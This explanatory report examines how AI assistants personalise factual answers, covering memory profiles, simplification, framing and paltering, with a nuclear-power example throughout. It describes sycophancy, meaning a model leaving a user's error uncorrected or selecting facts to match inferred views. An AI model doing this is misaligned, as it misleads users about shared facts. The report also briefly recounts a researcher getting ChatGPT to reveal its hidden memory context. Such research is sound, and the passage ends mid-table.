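# Which differences in factual content across users an AI should be allowed to make

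## What does it mean for an AI to give two people different facts?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write a new answer to every question and increasingly tailor it to the person asking, which is usually called personalisation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of people who took advice from personalised models over five days, uses the word for any adjustment of a system's behaviour to information about the individual user, whether given or inferred. This ranges from a friendlier greeting to a different conclusion. The difficult cases concern reference answers, meaning answers to questions about how things are, as opposed to creative work, companionship or a request to argue one side. Two people who ask the same factual question and get different answers may end up with different beliefs about the same facts.

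A ten-year-old, an engineer, an opponent of nuclear power, and a resident who lives a few kilometres from a plant might all ask an AI, "Is nuclear power safe?" The child might read that nuclear power stations split atoms to boil water, that bad accidents have happened but very rarely, and that smoke from burning coal harms many more people. The engineer might get deaths per terawatt-hour, estimates of how often reactor cores are damaged, and an account of cooling systems that work without electricity. The opponent might get several paragraphs on Chernobyl, Fukushima and radioactive waste, and nothing about coal. The resident might learn about evacuation zones, sirens and iodine tablets.

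Every sentence in all four answers could be true, yet the opponent would miss the strongest comparison in favor of nuclear power, while the child would get it. All four readers need to come away with the same core claims, which are the few facts on a question that everyone should take from the answer, whatever its length or level. Readers who get the same core claims, stated with the same certainty, have a shared factual baseline.

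### The layers of an answer

Two answers to the nuclear question can part ways at several points, and a check designed for one of them will miss the others.

| Layer | How two answers could differ |
|---|---|
| Whether the model answers | One person gets an answer, the other a refusal or the advice to ask a teacher |
| Claims | One answer ranks nuclear power among the safest sources of electricity; the other calls it too dangerous to use |
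| Truth | One correctly gives about thirty deaths from the Chernobyl explosion and from radiation sickness in the following months; the other wrongly puts the toll of the first night in the thousands |
| Selection of facts | One includes deaths from coal smoke; the other leaves them out |
| Order and space | Both mention Chernobyl, one in its opening paragraphs and the other in a closing half-sentence |
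| Framing | One sets nuclear power's death rate beside that of coal, which is hundreds of times higher; the other sets it beside that of wind, which is about the same |
| Stated certainty | One gives a single figure for later cancer deaths from Chernobyl; the other gives the wide range of published estimates |
| Wording and examples | One has "splitting atoms" and a kettle; the other has "fission" and a pressure vessel |

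A fact-checker going through an answer sentence by sentence will catch the false death toll but miss the omission of coal smoke. In this report, an omission means leaving out a true fact that would change what the reader concludes. The absence of the engineer's core-damage estimates from the child's answer does not count, because a child who had them would probably conclude the same thing. Emphasis is the order, space and prominence that an answer gives to the facts it includes. Framing is the choice of words, comparison or starting point used to present a fact.

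Some differences in content are correct because they reflect a relevant circumstance, which is a fact about the user that changes the right answer. Country of residence, for example, can change the answer to a legal question. The resident's address is relevant to how much danger an accident would pose to that person, but not to how many people nuclear power has killed. The opponent's opinion is not relevant to either question.

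### How a model learns who is asking

A user cue is anything that gives the model information about the person asking. *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, by the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, separates information that users provide from information that the system infers. A single message can contain both. A user who writes "I'm ten and this is for school" provides their age and purpose directly. The system may infer gender or ethnicity from a name at the foot of a pasted letter, and region and schooling from dialect or spelling. It can also infer opinions from loaded vocabulary. "How can they still claim these reactors are safe?" strongly suggests that the writer thinks the reactors are unsafe, although the writer doesn't say so. Earlier messages in the same conversation provide more cues.

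Other cues come from stored memory of previous conversations. The language model that produces the text does not by itself retain anything between chats. Companies can retrain a model on a person's data, but the memory systems researchers have studied mostly keep notes about the user and paste them into the model's input before the question.

ChatGPT users can write a short profile of themselves using a feature called custom instructions. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), published by OpenAI, reproduces the hidden message that contains this profile. The message introduces the profile as information from the user, adds that it is irrelevant to 99 per cent of requests, and instructs the model to acknowledge it only when a request directly relates to it. The profile comes next ("My name is Ashley", in the paper's experiments), followed by the user's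 question, so the model never receives the question alone. Even when the model doesn't mention the profile, the profile is still in the text and can shift the probabilities of the words that follow.

Automatic memory extends this to things users never set out to tell the AI. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT began saving individual notes during conversations in April 2024. A year later, a background process also began drawing on past chats, and in June 2026 OpenAI introduced a stronger version that keeps revising a general picture of the user. *Dreaming* compares two answers to a request for help with a trip to Singapore. Without memory, the plan includes temples and hawker centres. With memory, it favours wildlife parks and advises against hawker centres at busy times because this traveller dislikes cramped seating. Selecting by taste is helpful in a travel plan, but in a reference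 answer it could remove a fact the reader needs.

In *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (Embrace The Red, 2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes getting ChatGPT to print its hidden text. Below the saved notes were sections on how he liked his answers, topics from past conversations and facts about him, followed by his own messages from about forty recent chats. A last section listed technical details such as his country, local hour, device and average message length. Rehberger warns that models sometimes invent such material when asked for it, but he saw the same structure in two accounts. The programmer Simon Willison made a similar request, and the text he got back described him as a birdwatcher in Half Moon Bay, California, who was particularly fond of pelicans. *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes how remembered details had already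 affected a picture he requested of his dog in a pelican costume, to which ChatGPT added a sign with the name of his town.

A system can also retrieve only the notes that seem relevant to the question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study by researchers at Cambridge, Stanford and other universities, retrieved nine notes for each question and had the same model answer once with them and once without. Users preferred the answer with memory in 43 per cent of comparisons when the model was told to use memories only where they would meaningfully improve the answer, and in 35 per cent when it was encouraged to use personal context wherever possible. The researchers chose pairs of answers that differed substantially, so these figures do not describe everyday use, but they suggest that a line or two of hidden instruction makes a noticeable difference.

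ChatGPT's memory now draws on much more than old chats. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and ChatGPT may also use the name on the account. Memory can also change the queries ChatGPT uses for web searches. An opponent of nuclear power could therefore get a different selection of facts because the search returned different pages.

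### What the stored profile contains

Users deliberately create few of the entries in ChatGPT's memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined chat records donated by 80 ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe or the United States. The records of 65 people contained memory entries, 2,050 in all. The researchers searched the message that triggered each entry for words such as "remember", "save" or "forget", and found a request of this kind behind 84 entries, or 4 per cent. The system itself created the other 96 per cent.

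A word search can miss a request phrased in unusual terms, so the true share may be slightly lower, but it is unlikely to be much lower. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, allowing for typing errors and several languages, and put the share at 95 per cent. Both studies concern the older system of saved notes, which by September 2026 was no longer ChatGPT's default. The newer system relies even less on requests, so users presumably choose an even smaller part of what goes in, though they can correct the summary it shows them.

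Of the entries that Dash and colleagues studied, 52 per cent held psychological information, most often about what the person wanted. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, grade the entries against the user's history, and it rated 77 per cent as direct statements or paraphrases and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. In one of the weak entries, the request "Give me bands like Nirvana" was recorded as "User likes Nirvana." That is a fair guess, but the same kind of inference would record a pupil as an opponent of nuclear power if they asked for arguments against a local reactor because a school debate required them.

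Political opinions do enter such profiles. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers tried to plant views in ChatGPT's memory by stating them in conversation. ChatGPT saved a statement of support for diversity programs, "I support DEI programs", after one message, and an opinion on abortion after eight. A mistaken entry may also stay in memory. The experimental memory in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) stored observed facts, preferences, personality, demographics and predictions, and its instructions allowed an entry to be removed only if a new message directly contradicted it. Its designers chose that rule to imitate commercial systems, which tend to keep existing entries.

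### Differences that come from chance

Suppose the engineer and the opponent compare their answers and find that only one mentions coal. The profile may not have caused the difference. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software around it draws one at random, repeating this until the answer is complete. The same person can therefore ask the same question twice and get two different texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that answers from commercial services vary even at the setting that should always pick the most probable word.

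Same-user variation is the difference between an AI's repeated answers to the same user, and it has to be subtracted before a difference between users' answers can be attributed to who they are. Eloundou and colleagues illustrate this with a request for projects in "ECE", which ChatGPT sometimes took to mean education and sometimes engineering. If it picks each meaning half the time, for women's and men's names alike, then a random pair of answers, one to a woman and one to a man, has a one in four chance (½ × ½) of giving her education and him engineering. That pair would look like a stereotype even though the names had no influence. The reverse pair is just as likely, so the researchers measure how often each occurs and subtract one rate from the other, which in this case gives zero.

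The same caution applies to their most striking example. They asked an unfinished version of GPT-4o-mini "What is 44:4" under two names. The answer to Melissa was about adults and infants, and the answer to Anthony was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. After further training, the model answered under both names that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. One pair of answers is not enough to show that the names caused the original difference.

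### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when an accurate answer would correct or qualify what they said. It overlaps with personalisation, but each can occur without the other. A model that praises every question is sycophantic without adapting to anyone. The answer that tells the resident about the local evacuation plan is personalised but not flattering. A response is both sycophantic and personalised when the opponent writes that nuclear power kills more people than coal and the model leaves the error uncorrected because it has inferred the user's view.

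*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is the tendency to give overly affirmative responses, which increased most in the paper's tests when models had a memory profile of the user. Perspective sycophancy is the extent to which an answer reflects the user's viewpoint. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of sycophancy, because an answer can reflect a viewpoint through selection and emphasis alone and contain nothing that needs correcting.

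### How this differs from personalised search and news feeds

CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) notes that search engines and social media have for years been accused of showing users what matches their existing views. Those services choose and rank what other people wrote. The engineer and the opponent may find different articles at the top of the page, but if both open the same article, they read the same words, and a third person can check them. Dash and colleagues contrast platforms that mediate between creators and their audience with a system that takes part in the conversation itself. Because an assistant writes the content, personalisation can change the claims, framing and stated certainty within the text.

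Neither reader sees the other's answer. A feed is also private, but its items usually exist elsewhere, whereas an assistant's answer may exist only in one person's chat. Rehberger points out that one user may be unable to reproduce what another got because their histories differ. Willison ran into this while testing whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken. He realised that his profile had already supplied the location and had to start again. As of April 2026, CJR knew of no study that had directly tested how personalisation affects the presentation of news.

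ChatGPT can show users a list of the chats, notes or files behind a personalised response, but OpenAI cautions that the list may be incomplete. A shared link leaves the list out, so if the opponent forwards the nuclear answer to a friend this way, the friend sees no sign of the profile behind it.

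## Which differences help the reader without changing the facts?

If the child and the engineer who asked about nuclear power swapped answers, the child would struggle with the engineer's answer and the engineer would want more detail than the child's gave. But neither should find a new core claim or anything that contradicts their original answer. Six common adaptations can pass this test, though each can also go wrong.

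| Adaptation | What may change | What must stay the same | Done well | Done badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level | Vocabulary and sentence length | Claims and stated certainty | "For the same amount of electricity, coal kills far more people than nuclear power." | "Nuclear power never hurts anyone." |
| Depth | Mechanisms, figures, derivations | Core claims | The engineer gets core-damage estimates as well as the comparison with coal | The engineer gets core-damage estimates instead of the comparison with coal |
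| Examples | The illustration | The point, and the size of any number | For a teacher, a risk of 1 in 1,000 becomes one pupil in a large school | It becomes one pupil in a class, which makes the risk look over thirty times larger |
| Language and units | Language, currency, measures | Quantity and precision | "About 30 km" becomes "about 19 miles" | An English "billion" becomes a German "Billion", which is a thousand times larger |
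| Order of explanation | The starting point | The facts included, with enough space to notice them | A history student's answer opens with Chernobyl and continues with death rates | The death rates shrink to a closing half-sentence |
| Attention to a misconception | An added correction | The rest of the answer | A reader who mentioned smoke from cooling towers learns that the white cloud is water, then gets the usual answer | The correction fills the whole answer, and radioactive waste drops out |

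Correcting a misconception gives one reader a fact that another doesn't get. This is fine because the second reader never had the misconception, and both end up with the same understanding. But the correction should respond to something the reader wrote. An assistant that corrects an error it expects from "people like this" is guessing what the reader believes based on their identity.

### Relevant circumstances and identities

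"Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" has no single correct answer. It depends on whether the person is pregnant, has had a stomach ulcer or takes a blood thinner such as warfarin. The correct answer is a function of the question and the relevant circumstances:

correct answer = f(question, relevant circumstances)

Two people who take warfarin, and are otherwise in the same medical situation, should get the same facts about ibuprofen. The AI may explain them in plain words to one person and include the pharmacology for the other, but their names, dialects and politics should not affect which facts they get.

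A group that a user belongs to can change the right answer when the law or biology in question depends on it. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from American law. The compulsory draft applies to men but not to women, and an employer who bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. The researchers built eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike, so a model can't do well by always doing one or the other. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 were based on the assumption that models should treat groups the same. Their own questions name the groups and don't vary who is asking, but the same reasoning applies to users.

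Models can fail to use circumstances that matter. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied health conversations that ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the risk of 5,657 of them twice, first without and then with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the profile were rated high-risk with it. Ratings of fitness advice changed most. For example, a fasting plan that suits a healthy adult can harm someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder.

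In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, ChatGPT often adapted its tone and content to the user without adding the warning the user needed. It may not have had access to some of the information it missed, since the conversations begin in 2022, before ChatGPT had memory. The ratings also come from a model and measure risk, not actual injuries.

Telling the assistant more about the user does not fully solve this. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested health and financial advice from three leading models, using another model to rate its safety. For highly vulnerable users, the rating fell from 5 to 3 out of 7 when the judge could see the user's profile. Adding up to five facts about the user to the question did not close the gap, whether the facts were those users said they would disclose or those professionals considered most relevant.

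The opposite error is to change the content because of an identity that has no bearing on it. Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, asked five models 500 questions in ten subjects, with and without a mention of a disability. In one example, the user asked for help with a screen reader, which is software that reads text aloud, and then for a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation for pricing options. The model gave the full derivation when that was the only request, but after the question about the screen reader it left out every equation, compared options to insurance and offered to go through the mathematics if the user wanted. A blind user needs equations in a format the screen reader can read, but blindness has no bearing on whether the user can follow them.

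The average size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers compared single answers, and their main scores count lost content but not gained content, so the ordinary variation between answers to the same user would be enough to push the scores above zero. The human ratings are more convincing. People preferred the answer given without the disability in 82 per cent of 300 comparisons, compared with about half expected by chance.

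### Hard cases

Some personal traits are medically relevant. The usual lower limit for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is lower for women than for men. An AI may therefore correctly give a man and a woman with the same test result different answers about whether they have anaemia, but it should give them the same answer about what haemoglobin does.

Other traits only correlate with a relevant one. The sickle cell gene is more common in people with African ancestry, but it affects the health only of people who carry it, and a blood test can show who does. An assistant can tell every reader who is more likely to be a carrier and how to find out. Doctors have also used race as a stand-in for a relevant trait. The standard American equations for kidney function used to give Black patients a higher estimate than other patients of the same age and sex with the same blood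 result, which could delay treatment. In 2021 a task force of US kidney organisations recommended an equation without race.

An assistant may also infer a trait that the user never stated. Suppose someone asked about prenatal vitamins last month and asks about ibuprofen today. She may be pregnant, or she may have been asking for her sister. The assistant can write "If you are or might be pregnant, check with a doctor or pharmacist first", which is good advice for everyone and doesn't reveal the guess. This gives the reader part of the function f and lets her supply the circumstance herself. An inference can justify adding a conditional fact or asking the user a question, since a reader can skip a warning she doesn't need. It is a poor reason to remove a fact, because the reader can't notice that the fact is missing.

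A child's age changes the correct answer about a medicine dose or the minimum age for a job. For most other questions, it should affect only the reading level and how graphic the details are. If a ten-year-old asks whether anyone died at Chernobyl, the assistant should say that people did, but leave out descriptions of radiation burns. If the assistant considers a subject unsuitable, it can say "This is one to ask a grown-up you trust", which, unlike a comforting falsehood, at least lets the child know that there is more to learn. The assistant can also be wrong about who is a child, since short sentences and spelling mistakes may come from an adult who is learning English.

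### Which adaptations do users want?

For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 Americans in spring 2025, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each person saw 20 questions from a set of 60 and ticked the ones they would want a personalised answer to.

| Question | Share who wanted personalisation |
|---|---|
| What should I make for dinner tonight? | 65.7% |
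| What are some common therapy approaches I can use to manage anxiety? | 56.5% |
| What are the side effects of common blood pressure medicines? (shortened) | 43.2% |
| What are the symptoms of high blood pressure? | 31.4% |
| Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize? | 30.9% |
| How do I apply for a green card? | 23.3% |

People wanted personalisation for 34 per cent of objective questions and 48 per cent of subjective ones. Almost a third wanted a personalised answer about the Nobel Prize. The survey described personalisation as getting a different answer from the one other people get, without separating different wording from different facts, so these people may have wanted only a shorter answer or more background. Preferences are also a poor guide to which circumstances matter. Few people wanted a personalised answer about how to apply for a green card, although the right way to apply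 depends heavily on the applicant's family, job and immigration status.

Participants also chose which of their characteristics the chatbot should use. Most rejected race and gender for most questions. Black participants wanted the chatbot to consider their race in 16.7 per cent of questions and White participants in 11.1 per cent, while women wanted it to consider their gender in 23.0 per cent and men in 19.9 per cent. Demand was higher for some matters of taste, with 37 per cent wanting film suggestions to reflect their gender and 25 per cent wanting haircut suggestions to reflect their race. An earlier draft, *Personalization in Practice*, reports that when participants wrote their own instructions for a chatbot, only 14 of the 1,200 mentioned demographics.

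Black participants worried more than White participants about both stereotyped answers (6.4 against 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 10) and generic ones (6.2 against 4.8). Women also worried more than men about both. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, because personalisation risks stereotyping people, but turning it off leaves them with answers written for someone else.

In a second study, 800 people put 13 questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and sent back the answers. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, as many users would want. Film suggestions barely differed by gender, although many users wanted them to. Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods to men and women, which could raise legal problems in the United States. Some guesses about users were wrong. ChatGPT suggested Grindr, a dating app mainly for queer men, to 60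 people, two of whom identified as queer men. Most of the questions asked for recommendations, so the study provides much less evidence about reference answers.

### When is a simplification faithful?

Adjusting the reading level is the adaptation most likely to change the facts by accident, so it needs a stricter test. A reasonable one is that the simple version should follow from the full version, and readers should not have to unlearn it later.

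"Follow from" means that if the full version is true, the simple version must be true too. "Coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity" follows from a table of death rates, but "Nuclear power never hurts anyone" doesn't. "Should not have to be unlearned" means that a reader who later studies the subject can add to what they know without taking anything back. A child who learns that "you can't take five from three" has to give that up when they learn about negative numbers, whereas "if you have three apples, you can't give away five" remains true.

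The ban on unlearning also applies to true sentences that leave a false impression. In *Simplifications are Absolutists*, Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025) asked five models to define English words with several meanings. When asked simply for the definition of "bat", GPT-4o mini gave several meanings, including the animal and the sports equipment. Its simplified definition included only the animal. Everything in it was correct, but a child could conclude that the word has no other meaning.

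The researchers counted a definition as complete if it gave all the meanings or indicated that there might be others. Between 69 and 84 per cent of ordinary definitions passed, depending on the model. When the request was for "simple language", 22–44 per cent passed, and when it was for an explanation "like I am 5 years old", only 1–16 per cent did. Much of this loss was avoidable. Adding "Keep in mind that some words have more than one meaning" to the five-year-old request raised the share of complete answers from one model, Llama 4 Maverick, by 51 percentage points.

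The condition is not sufficient. If someone asks whether nuclear power is safe, an account of how reactors boil water follows from the full answer and never needs unlearning, but it doesn't answer the question. The simple version must also contain the core claims. The condition also shouldn't rule out approximations. Newton's laws are slightly inaccurate at any speed and badly wrong near the speed of light, but "at everyday speeds, these laws work almost perfectly" is easy to read, and a reader who later learns relativity won't have to unlearn it.

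Such qualifications take up space. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (2025) compares ordinary AI simplifications with versions that a model corrected against the source. The corrected versions were more accurate but often more complex.

### How human editors write for two audiences

Reference publishers have long written separate versions for different readers. The US National Cancer Institute's cancer summaries and the MSD Manual, a medical reference, both have separate versions for patients and health professionals. Simple English Wikipedia uses basic vocabulary and short sentences. Volunteers write and edit its articles separately from those on the main English Wikipedia, so a correction on one site doesn't automatically reach the other.

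The best evidence on whether plain-language rewriting preserves findings comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research and publishes a plain-language summary beside each scientific abstract. *Linguistic analysis of plain language summaries and corresponding scientific summaries* compares 275 such pairs from cancer reviews. The two versions differed in only seven pairs (2.5 per cent) on how conclusive the evidence was and which way it pointed. This measure is coarse, since a summary can keep the overall conclusion but leave out a side effect.

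*Do Cochrane summaries help student midwives understand the findings* reports a randomised trial that compared plain summaries with abstracts among 813 midwifery students. For a review with clear findings, 64 per cent of those who read the plain summary identified the right conclusion, against 60 per cent of those who read the abstract. For a review with uncertain findings, the figures were 39 and 43 per cent. Both differences could be due to chance, so the trial found no measurable harm from plain language. Most readers of either version misunderstood the uncertain evidence.

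Human editing is also uneven. *Cochrane plain language summaries are highly heterogeneous* reports that the summaries vary widely in length and adhere poorly to Cochrane's own writing standards.

### Does AI simplification keep the qualifications?

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts and looked for three ways a summary might broaden a conclusion. It might turn a result about some participants into a claim about a whole category of people, change "the treatment worked" to "the treatment works", or turn a finding that patients benefited from a therapy into advice to use it.

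Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. That number rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. Claude models broadened conclusions least. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in AI summaries than in summaries by medical experts.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and the prompts asked for summaries, not simple language. The researchers judged each summary against the original text, so they counted a broader claim as an error even where other evidence might support it. Still, a summary that drops "in this trial" claims more than its source supports.

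Readers may not interpret the shortened sentence as its writer intended. "Children like sweets" could mean some children, most or all. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that lay people, scientists and two leading models interpret such statements differently, and that the models may read them more broadly than the scientists who wrote them intended.

The more a text is simplified, the more content it tends to lose. In *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewrote texts for learners at different levels of Russian. On one set of texts, a score for similarity of meaning fell from 0.93 at the highest of three levels to 0.82 at the lowest, where the model often cut much of the content.

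Personalised explanations can help people understand. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 Americans without medical training read three of Cochrane's plain-language summaries, then discussed three other scientific abstracts with a chatbot, which wrote each of them a summary based on their questions. The average comprehension score was 9.03 with Cochrane's summaries and 9.83 with the chatbot's. The chatbot's summaries always came last, and the conversation itself may have helped, so tailoring may account for only part of the gain.

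In a separate test, the researchers gave five models profiles of the readers and checked the resulting summaries for accuracy. The source supported 97.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's simplified claims when the model had no profile, 95.2 per cent when it had a list of the reader's characteristics, and 92.3 per cent when the same information was written as a life story. The drop was larger for explanations that the model added itself. A check against medical literature confirmed 64 per cent of these without a profile and about 50 per cent with either kind of profile, although the check used only five short extracts and may have missed support elsewhere.

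Readers are unlikely to catch such errors. The 50 participants rated the chatbot's summaries above the expert ones on all nine qualities in the questionnaire, including faithfulness to the source, but their ratings barely correlated with how much they had understood.

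## When do omission, emphasis and framing mislead?

Suppose an AI tells an opponent of nuclear power about Chernobyl, Fukushima and radioactive waste, but nothing about coal. It tells a supporter about coal deaths, modern cooling systems and low carbon emissions. Both answers are accurate, but the opponent may conclude that nuclear power is dangerous and the supporter that it is safe. Neither has reasoned badly, because people normally assume that an answer includes whatever matters most to the question.

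### How a true answer can imply something false

The philosopher Paul Grice explains this assumption in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Conversation is usually cooperative, so listeners expect speakers to give as much information as its purpose requires, to have evidence for what they say, and to be relevant and clear. Grice compares this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

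These expectations let people communicate more than their words mean. In one of Grice's examples, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The driver will assume that the garage is, or at least may be, open, since the remark would otherwise be pointless. Grice calls such an unspoken message an implicature. If the passer-by knows that the garage is closed, the remark is still true, but it gives the driver a false belief.

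An omission can also imply something. Grice imagines a teacher whose reference for a philosophy job mentions only the candidate's excellent English and regular attendance. The employer knows that such letters normally discuss philosophical ability, so he notices the omission and concludes that the candidate has little. A person who asks whether nuclear power is safe usually doesn't know what a full answer contains. If the answer leaves out the comparison with coal, they may assume that no important comparison exists. Grice says that someone who breaks one of these expectations "quietly and unostentatiously" is liable to mislead.

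A speaker can also withhold information openly, for example by saying "I cannot say more". An assistant can do the same by writing "These are only the arguments against", so the reader knows the list is not complete.

### Is misleading as bad as lying?

A dying woman asks her doctor how her son is. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was well, but knows that he has since died. "He's fine" would be a lie, while "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be true but leave her with the same false belief. Many people think the doctor should choose the true sentence.

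Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading is no better than lying, all else being equal, except in certain special contexts, because the speaker has the same aim and the listener ends up equally deceived. Clea Rees's *Better Lie!* (2014) argues that misleading is generally worse, because it exploits the listener's trust in both what the speaker asserts and what the speaker implies, whereas a liar needs only the first kind of trust.

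Jonathan Webber, in *Honesty Distinguishes Lying From Misleading* (2015), defends the common view that lying is worse than misleading. He argues that people depend on each other for information, and that a lie does more damage to a speaker's credibility. If I catch you misleading me, I can no longer rely on what you imply, but I may still be able to rely on what you assert, so I can ask a direct question. If I catch you lying, I can't rely on either. Rees objects that a direct question helps only a listener who already suspects something. Webber replies that people should treat lying as worse because everyone needs assertions to remain credible, and that he doesn't claim a listener is better off being misled than lied to in every case.

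Even if Webber is right, this does little to help someone asking for a reference answer. An assistant that never asserts anything false but selects facts to please the user would be reliable for "How many people did Chernobyl kill?" and unreliable for "Is nuclear power safe?" An opponent of nuclear power could ask "Is coal worse?" and get a straight answer, but only if they thought to ask about coal.

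This debate is about deliberate deception, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (2021), a talk to a United Nations statistics panel, describes negligent misleading, which requires no intention to deceive. For example, a public health official truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 cases are falling, without considering that a shortage of tests might explain the fall and that the audience may not know about the shortage. What counts as negligence depends on the speaker's role. An official should check a claim that a bartender could innocently repeat to a friend. An assistant that millions of people consult for facts seems closer to the official.

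### How well do true statements deceive?

Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying by omission, by which it means staying silent while someone holds a mistaken belief. A true but one-sided answer written to mislead would therefore be a palter, even though it misleads by leaving out facts.

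In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing, so each owner asked what the buyer planned to do with it. All the buyers planned commercial development. Some said so, some lied and said they would build housing, and some paltered, which means they misled the owner with true statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

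| Buyer's answer | Owners who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price the owner would accept | Honesty rating after the truth came out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The differences between the palter and the lie could be due to chance. Before the researchers revealed the truth, owners trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally, so those who had heard a palter apparently didn't notice anything wrong. Afterwards, owners rated palterers about as dishonest as liars. In another experiment, people judged a palter more harshly when it answered a direct question than when the speaker volunteered it. Assistants are nearly always replying to a question.

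People are also more willing to palter, or mislead with true statements, than to lie. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start. One group could admit this or claim that the car had never had problems, and 55 per cent lied. The other group could admit it or say truthfully that the car drove smoothly and had started in freezing weather. In that group, 71 per cent chose to mislead, although paltering gave them a smaller chance of a bonus than lying gave the first group.

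The land experiment had fewer than thirty owners per condition, but the gap between 92 and 8 per cent is far too large to be explained by the small sample. The data are also in question because Harvard investigators concluded that one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who handled the data, three of the other four authors say that she did not help collect the data for either of these experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

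### The same fact in different words

Two answers can contain the same facts and still lead people to different conclusions. In the best-known demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against an imaginary disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read about the number of people saved, and another of 155 read about the number who would die.

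| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved: chosen by 72% | ⅓ chance that all 600 are saved, ⅔ chance that nobody is: chosen by 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die: chosen by 22% | ⅓ chance that nobody dies, ⅔ chance that all 600 do: chosen by 78% |

Both rows offer the same certain option and the same gamble, since 400 of the 600 people die if 200 survive. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (⅓ × 600). Yet the share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university teachers and doctors.

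Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and the wording sets that point. "Saved" suggests that all 600 would otherwise die, so each survivor is a gain. The first 200 lives gained feel more valuable than the next 200, which makes a sure gain attractive. "Die" suggests that all 600 are alive, so each death is a loss. Because the first 200 deaths feel worse than the next 200, people are willing to gamble on avoiding any deaths.

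This experiment measured choices rather than beliefs, so both groups might have given the same number if asked how many people would survive. Part of the effect may also arise because "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean "at least 200". But many reference questions ask for a judgement as well as a number. A reader deciding whether nuclear power is "safe" may reach a different verdict if its death rate appears beside coal's than if it appears beside wind's.

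### Six findings and two opposite beliefs

A small calculation shows how much the choice of findings alone can change a careful reader's conclusion. Suppose the resident near the nuclear plant asks whether a new reactor there will open on time. Three of the six available findings are favourable: the builder finished its last reactor on schedule, the regulator has approved the design, and the money is in place. The other three are unfavourable: the factory making the pressure vessel is behind schedule, a court is hearing a challenge to the site, and the region has too few welders.

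Before reading any of this, the resident thinks the reactor is as likely to open on time as not. That is a probability of 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after each finding:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the finding if the claim is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false)

Suppose the six findings are independent, and each favourable one is twice as likely if the reactor is going to open on time as if it isn't, while each unfavourable one is half as likely. Then each favourable finding doubles the odds of the reactor opening on time, and each unfavourable one halves them. Odds of *n* to 1 correspond to a probability of *n* ÷ (*n* + 1).

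| Findings in the answer | Odds that the reactor opens on time | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1 | 50% |
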